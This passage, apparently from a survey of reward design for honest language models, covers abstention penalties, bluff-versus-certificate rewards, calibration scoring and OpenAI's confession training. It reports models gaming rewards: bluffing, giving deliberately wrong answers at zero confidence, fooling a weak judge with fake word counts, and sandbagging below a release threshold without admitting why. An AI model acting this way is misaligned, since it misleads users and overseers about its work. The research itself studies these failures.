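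Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding abstentions with +0.5 or −0.5 instead of 0. By the same arithmetic as before, these rewards move the threshold for answering from 50% to 75% and 25%, respectively. The model shifted accordingly, abstaining on 33.7% and 15.4% of questions. They conclude that a reward of 0 is best because it gives the highest "truthfulness score", the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. But that score is the average of the three-valued reward over all questions, so the result is to be expected. The best reward depends on how much an abstention is worth to the user. If it is worth half a point, the model trained with +0.5 scores higher than the one trained with 0, by about 51.6 to 49.2.

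Errors also fell in larger models, though by less. On CRAG, the error rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 26.4% to 17.3%. Some of the caution carried over to other subjects. On grade-school mathematics, which was not in the training data, the 8B model's error rate fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and its accuracy rose slightly. R-Tuning carried over badly, producing a model that abstained on 91.3% of the same problems.

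The scheme depends heavily on the judge. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judging model with a simple rule-based check, the trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got almost none right. They attributed this to the rules missing partly correct answers and finer distinctions. If a check rejects right answers because of their wording, it penalizes answering more often than it should, and abstaining becomes the better choice.

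### When a bluff pays better than an attempt

In the set-ups so far, the checker could recognise a false answer. Bottman and Oblomkov study rewards that have to be given for a claim nobody has checked, such as the verdict that a program is correct. In their set-up, the verdict "correct" earns b points without any check. The verdict "buggy" must come with a certificate, here an input on which the program fails, and earns r points if a checker confirms the failure and nothing otherwise. On a faulty program, bluffing with "correct" therefore always earns b points, while answering "buggy" earns r points only if the certificate works.

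If the checker accepts a share p of the model's certificates, the average reward for an attempt is p·r. In a GRPO group of n answers, of which k are bluffs, the expected advantage of each bluff is (n − k)/n × (b − p·r). The fraction affects only the size of the advantage, so in every mixed group training favours attempts if p·r is greater than b and bluffs if it is smaller. One of their models found a valid counterexample in 73.5% of its attempts before training. If r and b were equal, p·r would be only 0.735b and training would favour bluffs. To favour attempts, r has to be more than about 1.36 times b.

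Programs that really are correct complicate this, because "correct" is the right verdict there. Rewarding it on those programs makes it more likely on faulty ones too. The full condition for a training step to make the model more honest about faulty programs is

p·r/b > 1 + κ.

- p is the share of certificates that the checker accepts, here giving more weight to programs on which the model still wavers between the two verdicts.
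- r is the payment for an accepted certificate.
- b is the payment for the unchecked verdict.
- κ (kappa) is the pull toward "correct" from the programs that are correct, relative to the push from the faulty ones.

The last term, κ, equals s × (W₁c)/(W₂b). W₁ and W₂ measure how uncertain the model's verdicts still are on correct and faulty programs, respectively, and c is how much more reward the right verdict earns than the wrong one on a correct program. The factor s measures how much an update on one kind of program changes the verdict on the other kind, relative to its effect on its own kind. As the verdicts on correct programs become more certain, W₁ and κ shrink toward zero, leaving only the comparison of p·r/b with 1.

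Bottman and Oblomkov define "honesty" as the share of faulty programs that the model calls buggy, which measures accuracy and does not by itself show sincerity. To check whether the models still encoded the right answers, they used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, which they had fitted before training the models. In ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, the probe's scores still separated the true cases from the false ones, so the models had kept the distinction even though their answers no longer reflected it.

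They tested the condition on Python programs, grade-school mathematics and Datalog, a simple logic language. In the Datalog tasks, the model has to say whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. They deliberately rewarded "it follows" without a proof, so that it counted as "correct". They considered a run collapsed if the model gave the honest verdict at most 20% of the time at the end. No run that started with p·r/b above 1 collapsed.

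On the mathematics problems the roles are reversed, and "I don't know" is the claim rewarded without a check. If errors carry a penalty L, adding L to every reward doesn't change which choice is better, and gives b = L and r = 1 + L. The model answered 70.1% of the training problems correctly, so the critical penalty is 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. In the experiments, it kept answering at a penalty of about 3 but stopped almost entirely at about 9. A penalty of 9 is meant to make a model answer only when it is 90% sure, yet this model learned to say "I don't know" to nearly every problem, though it was presumably surer of some than others.

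#### The race between checking and bluffing

The success rate p can rise during training because a checker rewards only certificates that work. To isolate this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded the answer "buggy" at random, with a probability equal to the model's starting success rate. Both give the same average reward at first, but the lottery gives no extra reward for a better certificate.

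Just below the threshold, at p·r/b = 0.95 on the easier Datalog task, all four runs with the checker fell to between 6% and 48% honest and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, while all four lottery runs collapsed. In the recovering runs, the success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which took the ratio past 1. The title *Honesty Is a Race* refers to whether attempts improve before bluffs replace them. If the attempts disappear first, the checker has nothing left to improve. Across nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five checked runs survived and no lottery run did.

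The race can be won only under a narrow range of conditions. On a harder Datalog task at a ratio of 0.92, Bottman and Oblomkov recorded a prediction in advance that each checked run had a 4% to 13% chance of winning within 160 steps. None of the three won, but they ended at 20% to 47% honest, while the lottery runs ended near zero.

#### The early dip and the ceiling

Even when the ratio is above the threshold, honesty can fall before it rises, because κ is large at the start. On the easier Datalog task, 1 + κ began at about 3.7. Honesty in runs at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to between 94% and 98%. On Python programs, honesty at a ratio of 1.25 fell nearly to zero and was still recovering when training ended. A developer who stopped during the dip would conclude that the reward had failed.

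Removing the correct programs from the training set removes κ, and the dip disappeared in the one run where this was done. After ten steps, the model caught 92% of faulty programs, compared with 26% when the correct programs were included. But after thirty steps, it called every correct program buggy.

The same thing happens more slowly if the reward for the honest verdict is too large. Rewarding "buggy" also makes the model more likely to give that verdict on correct programs, and above a certain ratio this effect outweighs the reward for judging them correctly. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that this ceiling would be about 2.2 for both Python models. At a ratio of 2, the models recognised 79% and 78% of correct programs after training, roughly as many as before. At a ratio of 3, they recognised only 45% and 52%. They were catching most of the faulty programs by then, so a developer who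 measured only that would have missed the damage.

#### Generous, then cut

These results suggest that developers who want to end with a low reward for certificates can first train with the checker while keeping the ratio p·r/b above 1, which improves the certificates and lets κ fade. They can then lower the reward once the model's success rate is high enough to keep the ratio above 1 at the new level.

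On the harder Datalog task, a first phase that rewarded only valid certificates raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. At the lower reward, the ratio was then 1.07, whereas it would have been 0.92 with the original model. The three runs from the improved model never fell below 67% honest and ended at 78% to 82%. The three runs that started at the lower reward fell to between 4% and 15% honest, and none got back above 47%.

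The models in these experiments had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and training lasted at most 200 steps. Most of the detailed evidence comes from one small model on artificial logic puzzles. Each Python setting had a single run, and those runs narrow the threshold only to between 0.95 and 2. The code task is also artificial because hidden tests could have exposed the faulty programs, but the reward did not include them. The threshold would be different under standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. The exact numbers may not carry over to a large assistant. The comparison behind them is more general, since any reward for an unchecked claim competes with the reward for a checked one, and a developer can measure p before training starts.

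### Checking long answers claim by claim

An answer to "Tell me about this television" may contain thirty claims, some true and some false, and a single score for the whole answer doesn't show which claims are false. Several teams have therefore built rewards that check each claim separately. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) at Meta used a language model to extract the claims, a search engine to look for evidence, and a language model to decide whether the evidence supports each claim. They cut the time this takes from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds, which is fast enough for training.

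A model may raise its score by saying less, since an answer with one safe fact contains no errors. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried different combinations of three reward terms. The precision term is F/(T + 1), where T is the number of claims in an answer and F is the number that have support. The detail term grows with the logarithm of 1 + F. The relevance term adds a bonus if a judging model prefers the answer to the original model's. The table shows averages over six benchmarks for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows how often a stronger judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's.

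| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a heavy weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

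When only precision was rewarded, the total number of claims fell from about 46 to about 40, and the whole reduction came from unsupported claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report much shorter answers in other experiments that rewarded only factuality. The "+ 1" in their formula may explain the difference, because it gives an answer with one true claim a score of only 1/2 and an answer with fifty true claims a score of 50/51.

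The model padded its answers with irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, it said that he was an immigration attorney, admitted that it had few details and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the detail term improved both factual measures but made this problem worse. The relevance term largely fixed it. Similarly, an AI assistant in a shop might answer a question about one television's resolution with an accurate and thorough history of television.

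Other methods do make models say less. Before using rewards, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained the model to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers. This raised precision to 55.9% but cut supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. The most precise of several answers to the same question is often the shortest.

### All or nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give no partial credit in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their reward is 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between the whole answer and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 if it finds any. They check the answer in a single pass and count individual claims only when evaluating the finished model. They argue that a finer-grained score gives a model more chances to exploit quirks of the checker, for instance by changing its style.

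An all-or-nothing reward strongly encourages a model to leave out doubtful details. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with ten claims passes about 60% of the time, and one with twenty claims about 36%. Dropping one claim that has a 50% chance of passing doubles the chance of earning the reward. The reward does nothing to stop the model from leaving out true claims as well. A claim that the retrieved pages never mention passes whether or not it is true.

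"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it always earns the full point, the same as a right answer. In the earlier formula, this makes the threshold t equal to 1, so an uncertain answer is never worth giving. The model kept answering because of the penalty for moving away from its starting probabilities and a rule that stopped training if its score on any of several tests of general ability fell by more than 10%.

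Even so, after this training, Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model, had a 39.3% lower rate of false claims in long answers and made nearly as many correct claims as before. On short questions, its share of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, mostly because it abstained more. When told to guess anyway, it was about as accurate as the original, so it had not lost the knowledge. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for a model trained on a claim-by-claim score.

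Two other papers use the reward itself to discourage answers with too little detail. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also gives a reward of 1 only if every claim has support, but subtracts a penalty that is largest for an answer with no extra detail and zero for a highly detailed one. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a checklist of facts that the original model could state correctly, and rewards an answer for covering them as well as for making true claims. This limits the demand for detail to facts the model has some chance of knowing.

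An outside test by Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, gave less encouraging results. They retrained several models with each reward, claim-by-claim and all-or-nothing, and used a score out of 100 that combines precision with the number of supported claims, so a model cannot do well by saying very little. On Llama 3.1 8B, both rewards raised the score from 61.5 to about 68. On Qwen3-8B, which started at 65.6, neither changed it by more than half a point, and on the smaller Qwen3-4B both lowered it slightly. If the all-or-nothing reward had removed false claims and kept the true ones, as Chen, Asai and colleagues found, the score for Qwen3-8B should have risen. The disagreement suggests that the gains depend on the model and the set-up. It doesn't show that the original result was wrong, because Luo and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method and used different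 training questions and benchmarks.

Whole-answer abstention cut Qwen3-8B's score from 65.6 to 30.2 and Llama's from 61.5 to 24.2, because refusing to answer discards the true claims along with the false ones. Luo and colleagues instead train a model on examples in which each reasoning step is labeled "reliable" or "unreliable" based on a search for evidence, and the final answer keeps mainly what came from the reliable steps. This raised the scores to 69.1 and 71.8. With a further round of training for some of the models, the method also cut the time needed to generate answers by up to 37%, because the models left more out.

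## Rewards for stated confidence

A penalty for errors sets the same confidence threshold for every user, although some need to be more certain than others. If the assistant states a probability with its answer, each user can apply their own threshold. But the probability is only useful if it is reliable, so the reward has to depend on the stated probability.

An assistant is calibrated if each level of confidence it states matches how often it is right at that level. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Any single answer is either right or wrong, so its "chance of being right" here means the share of right answers across many questions that look alike to the model.

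### Scoring a probability

The obvious reward penalizes a model by the gap between its stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. This trains the model to exaggerate. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states 0.7, the gap is 0.3 seven times in ten and 0.7 three times in ten, for an average penalty of 0.42. If it states 1, the gap is 0 seven times in ten and 1 three times in ten, for an average penalty of 0.30.

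A scoring rule is proper if no stated confidence scores better on average than the true chance of being right. The best-known proper rule is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. It squares the gap. If the chance of being right is p and the stated confidence is q, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term (q − p)² is the penalty for misstating the chance, and it is zero only when q equals p. The term p(1 − p) depends on how uncertain the answer is, and no choice of q can reduce it. For the 70% answer, the average penalty is 0.21 if the assistant says 0.7 and 0.30 if it says 1.

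The logarithmic score is also proper. It gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so the penalty for a wrong answer is about 4.6 at 99% confidence and infinite at 100%. The Brier penalty, by contrast, never exceeds 1.

### Paying for the answer as well

The Brier score has a serious flaw when it is the only reward, because a model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knows to be false and stating a confidence of 0. The lowest expected penalty for an answer is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is right, and this is zero both when the answer is certain to be right and when it is certain to be wrong.

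Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. It gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. If the model states the true chance p that its answer is right, the average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This grows with p, so the model does best by giving its best answer and stating the true chance that it is right. The table gives the average rewards when the best answer has a 70% chance of being right.

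| Answer | Brier score alone | Correctness minus Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer, confidence 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 |
| Best answer, confidence 1 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| Deliberately wrong answer, confidence 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the television shop, "Probably not, about 20% likely" amounts to answering "no" with 80% confidence and earns an average reward of 0.64. "Yes, it has 8K", stated as a certainty, earns an average of −0.6. "The sheet does not say" earns 0 at best, because a checker that compares answers with the real screen would mark it wrong. RLCR never makes abstaining the best choice, so it trains the model to guess and to state how likely the guess is to be right.

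Damani and colleagues also tried the Brier score as the only reward, on a model they had already trained for accuracy. The model's accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, which earned a perfect Brier score.

### What RLCR did to accuracy and calibration

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and its confidence in the answer.

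The table shows results on HotpotQA and six other tests, which ranged from obscure trivia to graduate-level science. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are sorted into ten bands by confidence.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
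| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness, with half a point for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54% | 0.35 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a percentage point and almost eliminated the calibration error there. On the other tests, training for correctness alone made calibration worse than no training. RLCR halved the untrained model's error, but the remaining average gap of 21 points is still large. The reward for abstaining helped much less, probably because it only teaches a model whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%.

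Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Requiring an analysis from the model trained only for correctness reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without one.

Training on mathematics gave similar results. On mathematics problems, RLCR matched the accuracy of correctness-only training (72.7% against 72.9%) and cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. On other subjects, it cut the error from 0.49 to 0.25 but lost 1.6 points of accuracy. In one variant, the model first imitated 500 examples of careful analysis, which improved calibration further but reduced accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%. Damani and colleagues found that this model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this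 raised accuracy to 49.8%.

They also checked whether the confidences were consistent. If only one answer to a question can be right, a model's confidences in its different answers should add up to no more than 1. The RLCR model's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar material the totals often exceeded 1, so the model was still giving high confidence to contradictory answers.

### Rewards that a model cannot game

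Tan and colleagues use the term "confidence reward hacking" for when a model deliberately answers wrongly or abstains, with low confidence, because this earns more reward than a real attempt. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one, with slopes f′(c) and g′(c). They worked out that, in theory, a reward gives no incentive for this hacking if and only if three conditions hold.

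- At every c, c·f′(c) + (1 − c)·g′(c) = 0. A model whose chance of being right is c then gains nothing by nudging its stated confidence up or down.
- As c rises, f never falls and g never rises.
- As c approaches 0, f is at least as large as g, so being right pays at least as well as being wrong even at the lowest confidence.

These conditions allow ties. A plain reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong meets all three, although it gives the model no reason to state its confidence accurately. If f always rises and g always falls, the true chance is the single best number to state.

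The last condition limits the weight of the Brier penalty. With weight k, a right answer at confidence 0 earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so k must not exceed 1. RLCR uses exactly 1. With a weight of 2, an honest answer earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative whenever p is below 50%. The logarithmic score fails the condition at every weight, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 0. With a weight of 1, giving up earns more on average than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. Developers can still use this score if they forbid very low confidences and give it a small weight. Tan and colleagues used a weight of about 0.19.

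Damani and colleagues found that a model trained on an artificial guessing game with correctness plus the logarithmic score as its reward soon gave an invalid answer with confidence 0 nearly every time. The same reward did little harm on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%. Tan and colleagues looked for gaming of the reward on more datasets by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on two collections of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath, and on HotpotQA, both intact and with two of each question's sources removed. The table shows the model's accuracy.

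| Reward | Can a model game it? | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA, sources removed | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 67.4% | 42.4% | 42.0% | 65.7% |
| Brier score alone | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness, Brier weight 2 | Yes | 67.1% | 0.0% | 28.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness, logarithmic weight 1 | Yes | 63.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% | 64.7% |
| Correctness, logarithmic weight 0.19 | Not at the confidences allowed | 66.6% | 43.3% | 41.9% | 65.4% |
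| Correctness, Brier weight 1 (RLCR) | No | 66.8% | 40.6% | 41.7% | 65.0% |

When sources were missing, the damage varied between questions. Compared with correctness-only training, a Brier weight of 2 lowered accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. For each of three questions, Tan and colleagues printed eight answers from the end of that run. The model answered one question every time, with 60% or 70% confidence. On another, it wrote "Unknown" or something similar with confidence 0 six times out of eight, and on the last it gave up all eight times.

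The theory identifies when gaming would raise a model's reward, but it does not predict whether a model will learn to do it in training. With a Brier weight of 2, the model kept trying to solve BigMath problems, even hard ones that it got right only a third of the time. On DeepMath, the reward that ruined the small Qwen model did not ruin a newer one with 4 billion parameters. A Gemma model from Google gamed the Brier score but not the logarithmic one, although the logarithmic score should be more dangerous. Tan and colleagues leave the reasons to future work.

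"Unknown, confidence 0" is an honest reply, and a developer who wants a model to abstain when its confidence is below 50% could choose a Brier weight of 2 to get this behaviour. But the reward gives the same score to a made-up company name with confidence 0, which becomes a falsehood if an app shows the answer without the number. A model that gives up on hard questions during training also stops practising them.

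### Leaning towards boldness or caution

Under RLCR, overstating or understating the chance of being right by 0.2 lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Other rewards that meet the conditions penalize the two errors unequally. One that Tan and colleagues tested gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If the true chance is 70%, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by about 0.13, while stating 50% lowers it by about 0.05. A model that cannot estimate its chances exactly therefore does better to understate them than to overstate them.

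Tan and colleagues place such rewards on a spectrum from overconfident to underconfident. Correctness-only training is at the overconfident end because it doesn't penalize misstated confidence, RLCR is in the middle, and the lopsided reward just described is at the underconfident end. The small Qwen model's results mostly followed this order. After correctness-only training on BigMath, the model stated about 99% confidence on average and was right 67% of the time, a gap of 32 points. The gap was 18 points for the reward next to correctness-only on the spectrum, 2 for RLCR and less than 1 for the lopsided reward. On HotpotQA with sources removed, the gaps for the same four rewards were 55, 23, 6 and 5 points, so even the lopsided reward left the model slightly overconfident.

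On DeepMath, the lopsided reward, which favours caution, lowered accuracy to 26.4%, compared with 42.4% when the reward depended only on correctness. The lopsided reward meets all three conditions, so an incentive to fail doesn't explain the drop. Tan and colleagues suggest that it steers an overconfident model towards its less confident answers early in training. Those answers are more often wrong, so there are fewer right answers to reinforce.

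### Numbers, words and long answers

People seldom talk in percentages. A shop assistant would say "I doubt it", and a long answer may contain both certain statements and guesses. A model can also misunderstand the scale. In a few of Tan and colleagues' runs, the model's average confidence stayed near 10 out of 100 while its written analysis sounded sure. They think the model took the scale to run from 0 to 10.

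In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also used numbers, but attached one from 0 to 10 to each sentence of a long answer. During training, another model checked each sentence against evidence, and a logarithmic score compared the result with the stated number. They argue that software can easily read and filter such numbers, while phrases like "I believe" are much harder to process or evaluate. On three sets of questions, their models were better calibrated and about 20 times faster than an established method that generates several answers and measures how far they agree.

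Zhang and colleagues' method does not penalise a false sentence if the confidence score after it is low. The reward for confidence scores alone would therefore be as high for a page of false sentences marked 0 as for a page of true ones marked 10. To keep the answers useful, they combine this reward with others, including one for informativeness. Under Tan and colleagues' third condition, those other rewards must provide all of the incentive to be correct.

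A developer can also train with numbers and turn them into words afterwards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train a model to put a numerical confidence on each sentence. A second model then rewrites the answer with matching hedges, such as "probably" or "I'm fairly sure". They kept the stages separate partly because reinforcement learning tends to produce a few stock phrases, and because a developer can then change the style for a new audience without repeating the training. Human judges preferred the resulting hedges to those of the strongest rival method 96% of the time on average. They mainly aim to match the stated confidence to the model's own confidence, a form of sincerity that a model can lack even if it is calibrated against the facts.

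Converting between hedging phrases and numbers, in either direction, requires someone to decide what probability a word like "probably" stands for. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a procedure in which one language model lists hedging phrases and another uses each phrase in 20 sentences about matters nobody can verify, presumably so that knowledge of the facts does not affect the ratings. Evaluator models then score the confidence that each sentence conveys, giving up to 180 scores per phrase. The result is a spread of values, which seems right for a word like "probably". But a shopper may interpret the word differently from the models. If the system uses "probably" for 60% and the shopper takes it to mean 90%, the shopper is misled even if the system gets a perfect score in training.

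### Calibrated and uninformative

Suppose 20 of a shop's 100 televisions have 8K, and an assistant answers "no, 80% sure" about every one of them. It is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help the customer tell the sets apart. A better assistant notices that none of the 60 cheapest sets has 8K and that half of the other 40 do. It says "no" with certainty about the cheapest 60 and "no, 50% sure" about the rest. This assistant is also perfectly calibrated, and both are right 80 times in 100. But under RLCR it earns an average of 0.70 per answer, compared with 0.64 for the first, because the Brier penalty is smaller when the uncertainty is confined to fewer cases. Training on the Brier score therefore rewards an assistant for separating the cases it can be sure about from those it can't, as well as for being calibrated.

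Calibration error does not detect this difference, so researchers also report how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first assistant scores 0.5, which is chance level, and the second scores 0.875. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, the model trained for correctness scored 0.50 and the RLCR model scored 0.69. On a common-sense test, the correctness-trained model looked well calibrated because it claimed 85% to 100% confidence on every answer and happened to be right about 90% of the time.

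A low overall calibration error can also hide errors that cancel out. After RLCR training on BigMath, Tan and colleagues' small Qwen model had a calibration error of only 0.02. On easy problems it was right 95% of the time and stated 86% confidence on average. On hard ones it was right 31% of the time and stated 50%, so someone who uses it only for hard problems will find it badly overconfident.

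A doctor who is told "tuberculosis, 40%" will want to know what else it could be, even if the 40% is accurate. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR so that the model lists several answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty. On a medical dataset where a case can have several acceptable diagnoses, three diagnoses from this model included 0.77 right ones on average, compared with 0.65 from asking an ordinary RLCR model three times. However, its first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary model. On programming tasks, the first answer improved as well, from 27% to 48% correct.

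Like a reward model's scores, all these rewards depend on who or what judges the answers. For HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer, so a calibrated confidence of 70% meant a 70% chance of matching it. If evaluators judged the answers instead, it would mean a 70% chance of their approval.

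## Rewards for reporting what the model believes

The rewards for confidence all need someone who knows whether an answer was right. When nobody knows, a developer might reward sincerity instead, but that requires comparing what the model asserts with what it believes, and developers usually have no reliable way to read a model's beliefs.

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of how to train a capable model to say what it believes, even about things its developers cannot observe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed it in 2021. "Latent" here means hidden from the person asking.

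Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, model the problem mathematically. They represent the world as a causal diagram, which shows what influences what and with what probability, and the AI's beliefs about the world as another. They define an answer as honest if it is the most probable one according to the AI's beliefs. An assistant that thinks there is a 20% chance that a television has 8K is therefore honest if it answers "no" when asked whether it does.

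### The referee and the video review

Friedl and colleagues explain the incentives with the example of a football referee who relies on his linesmen to call offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. When they wrongly report a player offside and the referee repeats it, his call is honest but false because he lacked the correct information. Another referee believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, though their reports are always correct. He ignores an accurate report and disallows a good goal. His call is also honest but false, but he had the correct information and rejected it because of a false belief about his linesmen.

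Now suppose that an infallible video review checks every call after the match, and referees earn a point for each correct one. A referee who thinks a player is 90% likely to be offside expects 0.9 points from calling offside and 0.1 from the opposite call. He always expects to score highest by saying what he believes, even if his beliefs are wrong. A reward for truth can therefore make sincerity the best policy without anyone checking what the referee believes.

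Training complicates this, because an update reinforces the calls that scored rather than those the referee expected to score. It would push the suspicious referee to follow his linesmen whatever he thought of them. Friedl and colleagues rely here on an earlier theorem, which shows that in almost all environments of a certain kind, an AI that chooses well under every change of circumstances must have learned an accurate picture of how its environment works. If the AI also has enough information to settle the question, its best guess is the truth, so honest answers and true answers are the same.

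### Where the conditions fail

The argument depends on the video review. If the reviewer makes random mistakes, the best policy may still be to say what one believes, but predictable mistakes are worse. Suppose evaluators mark a shop assistant's answers against the product sheets, and the sheets for one brand always list 8K for sets that have 4K. An assistant that has learned this earns a point for answering "8K" and nothing for correctly answering "4K". Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator's mistakes in training can be learned, every fully capable AI will be an "evaluation simulator", meaning that it gives the answer the evaluator would give.

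Removing the mistakes from training is not enough either. If every sheet used in training is correct, an assistant that reports the resolution gets the same score as one that reports what a reader of the sheet would conclude. The two differ only after release, when a sheet is wrong, so training that selects on scores alone could produce either. This is why no method based only on behaviour can guarantee an honest model if the evaluator could be wrong anywhere outside the training questions (the impossibility result).

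The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't estimate how often training goes wrong. It assumes that training doesn't favor one model over another when both score equally well, but real training starts from a pretrained model, and one kind of answer may be much easier for that model to learn. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that use the model's internals. Developers have tried both making honesty the easier way to earn the reward and building rewards from the model's activations.

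### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that separates the reward for honesty from the reward for everything else.

1. The model answers a request, and the usual reward scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, style and so on.
2. A message then asks the model for a "confession". In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls.
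3. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, by how complete and accurate it is.
4. Training applies this score only to the confession, so an admission never lowers the score of the answer.

In the television shop, an assistant that claimed "It has 8K" would keep any reward that answer earned. It could then earn more by reporting that the sheet did not give the resolution.

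OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as cheating on tests, breaking instructions and hallucinating. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher, because the 4.4% is out of all cases, including those without violations. If the model had broken instructions in half of the cases, for example, it would have left about 9% of its violations unconfessed.

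Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that the judge of a model's confession can be fallible, like the judge of its answer, as long as honesty is the easier way to score well. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the checker, so cheating has the higher expected reward. Even if the model could also trick the confession judge half the time, it would do better to confess if the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time. Admitting to a cheat is easy because the model can point to the evidence.

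OpenAI tested this by training against a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write sentences that alternated between exactly 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge increasingly passed answers that broke the rule. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model confessed to nearly all its failures.

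Most of the missed violations came from confusion, because either the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. A confession cannot reveal an error the model has not detected, as one would expect from a reward for sincerity. The experiments were also small for a model of this size.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, it became more likely to say that it had broken an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. Confessions got worse in one test, where the model was told that a score above 50% would stop its release. Some models deliberately answer badly in that situation. After training, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay under the limit.

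They also gave confessions to a monitor, a second model that looks for signs of what influenced an answer. The monitor often did worse with the confession than with the model's written reasoning, though the confession sometimes helped. These tests mostly concerned the influence of hints and biases, which confessions are not designed to report. A confession also follows a fixed form, so it may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

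The argument from ease can fail when an offence is hard to detect. Let a be the chance that the judge accepts an honest admission and d the chance that it accepts a false denial. Honesty has the higher expected reward when a is greater than d. For a sentence with the wrong number of words, a is close to 1. But if an offence is so subtle that the judge would almost never find it, d might be 0.99, and if the judge sometimes can't follow the explanation, a might be 0.9. Denial then has the higher expected reward. The impossibility result applies here too, because the judge of a confession is still an evaluator, and the result matters most for offences that developers can't discover any other way.

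### When nothing rewards the admission

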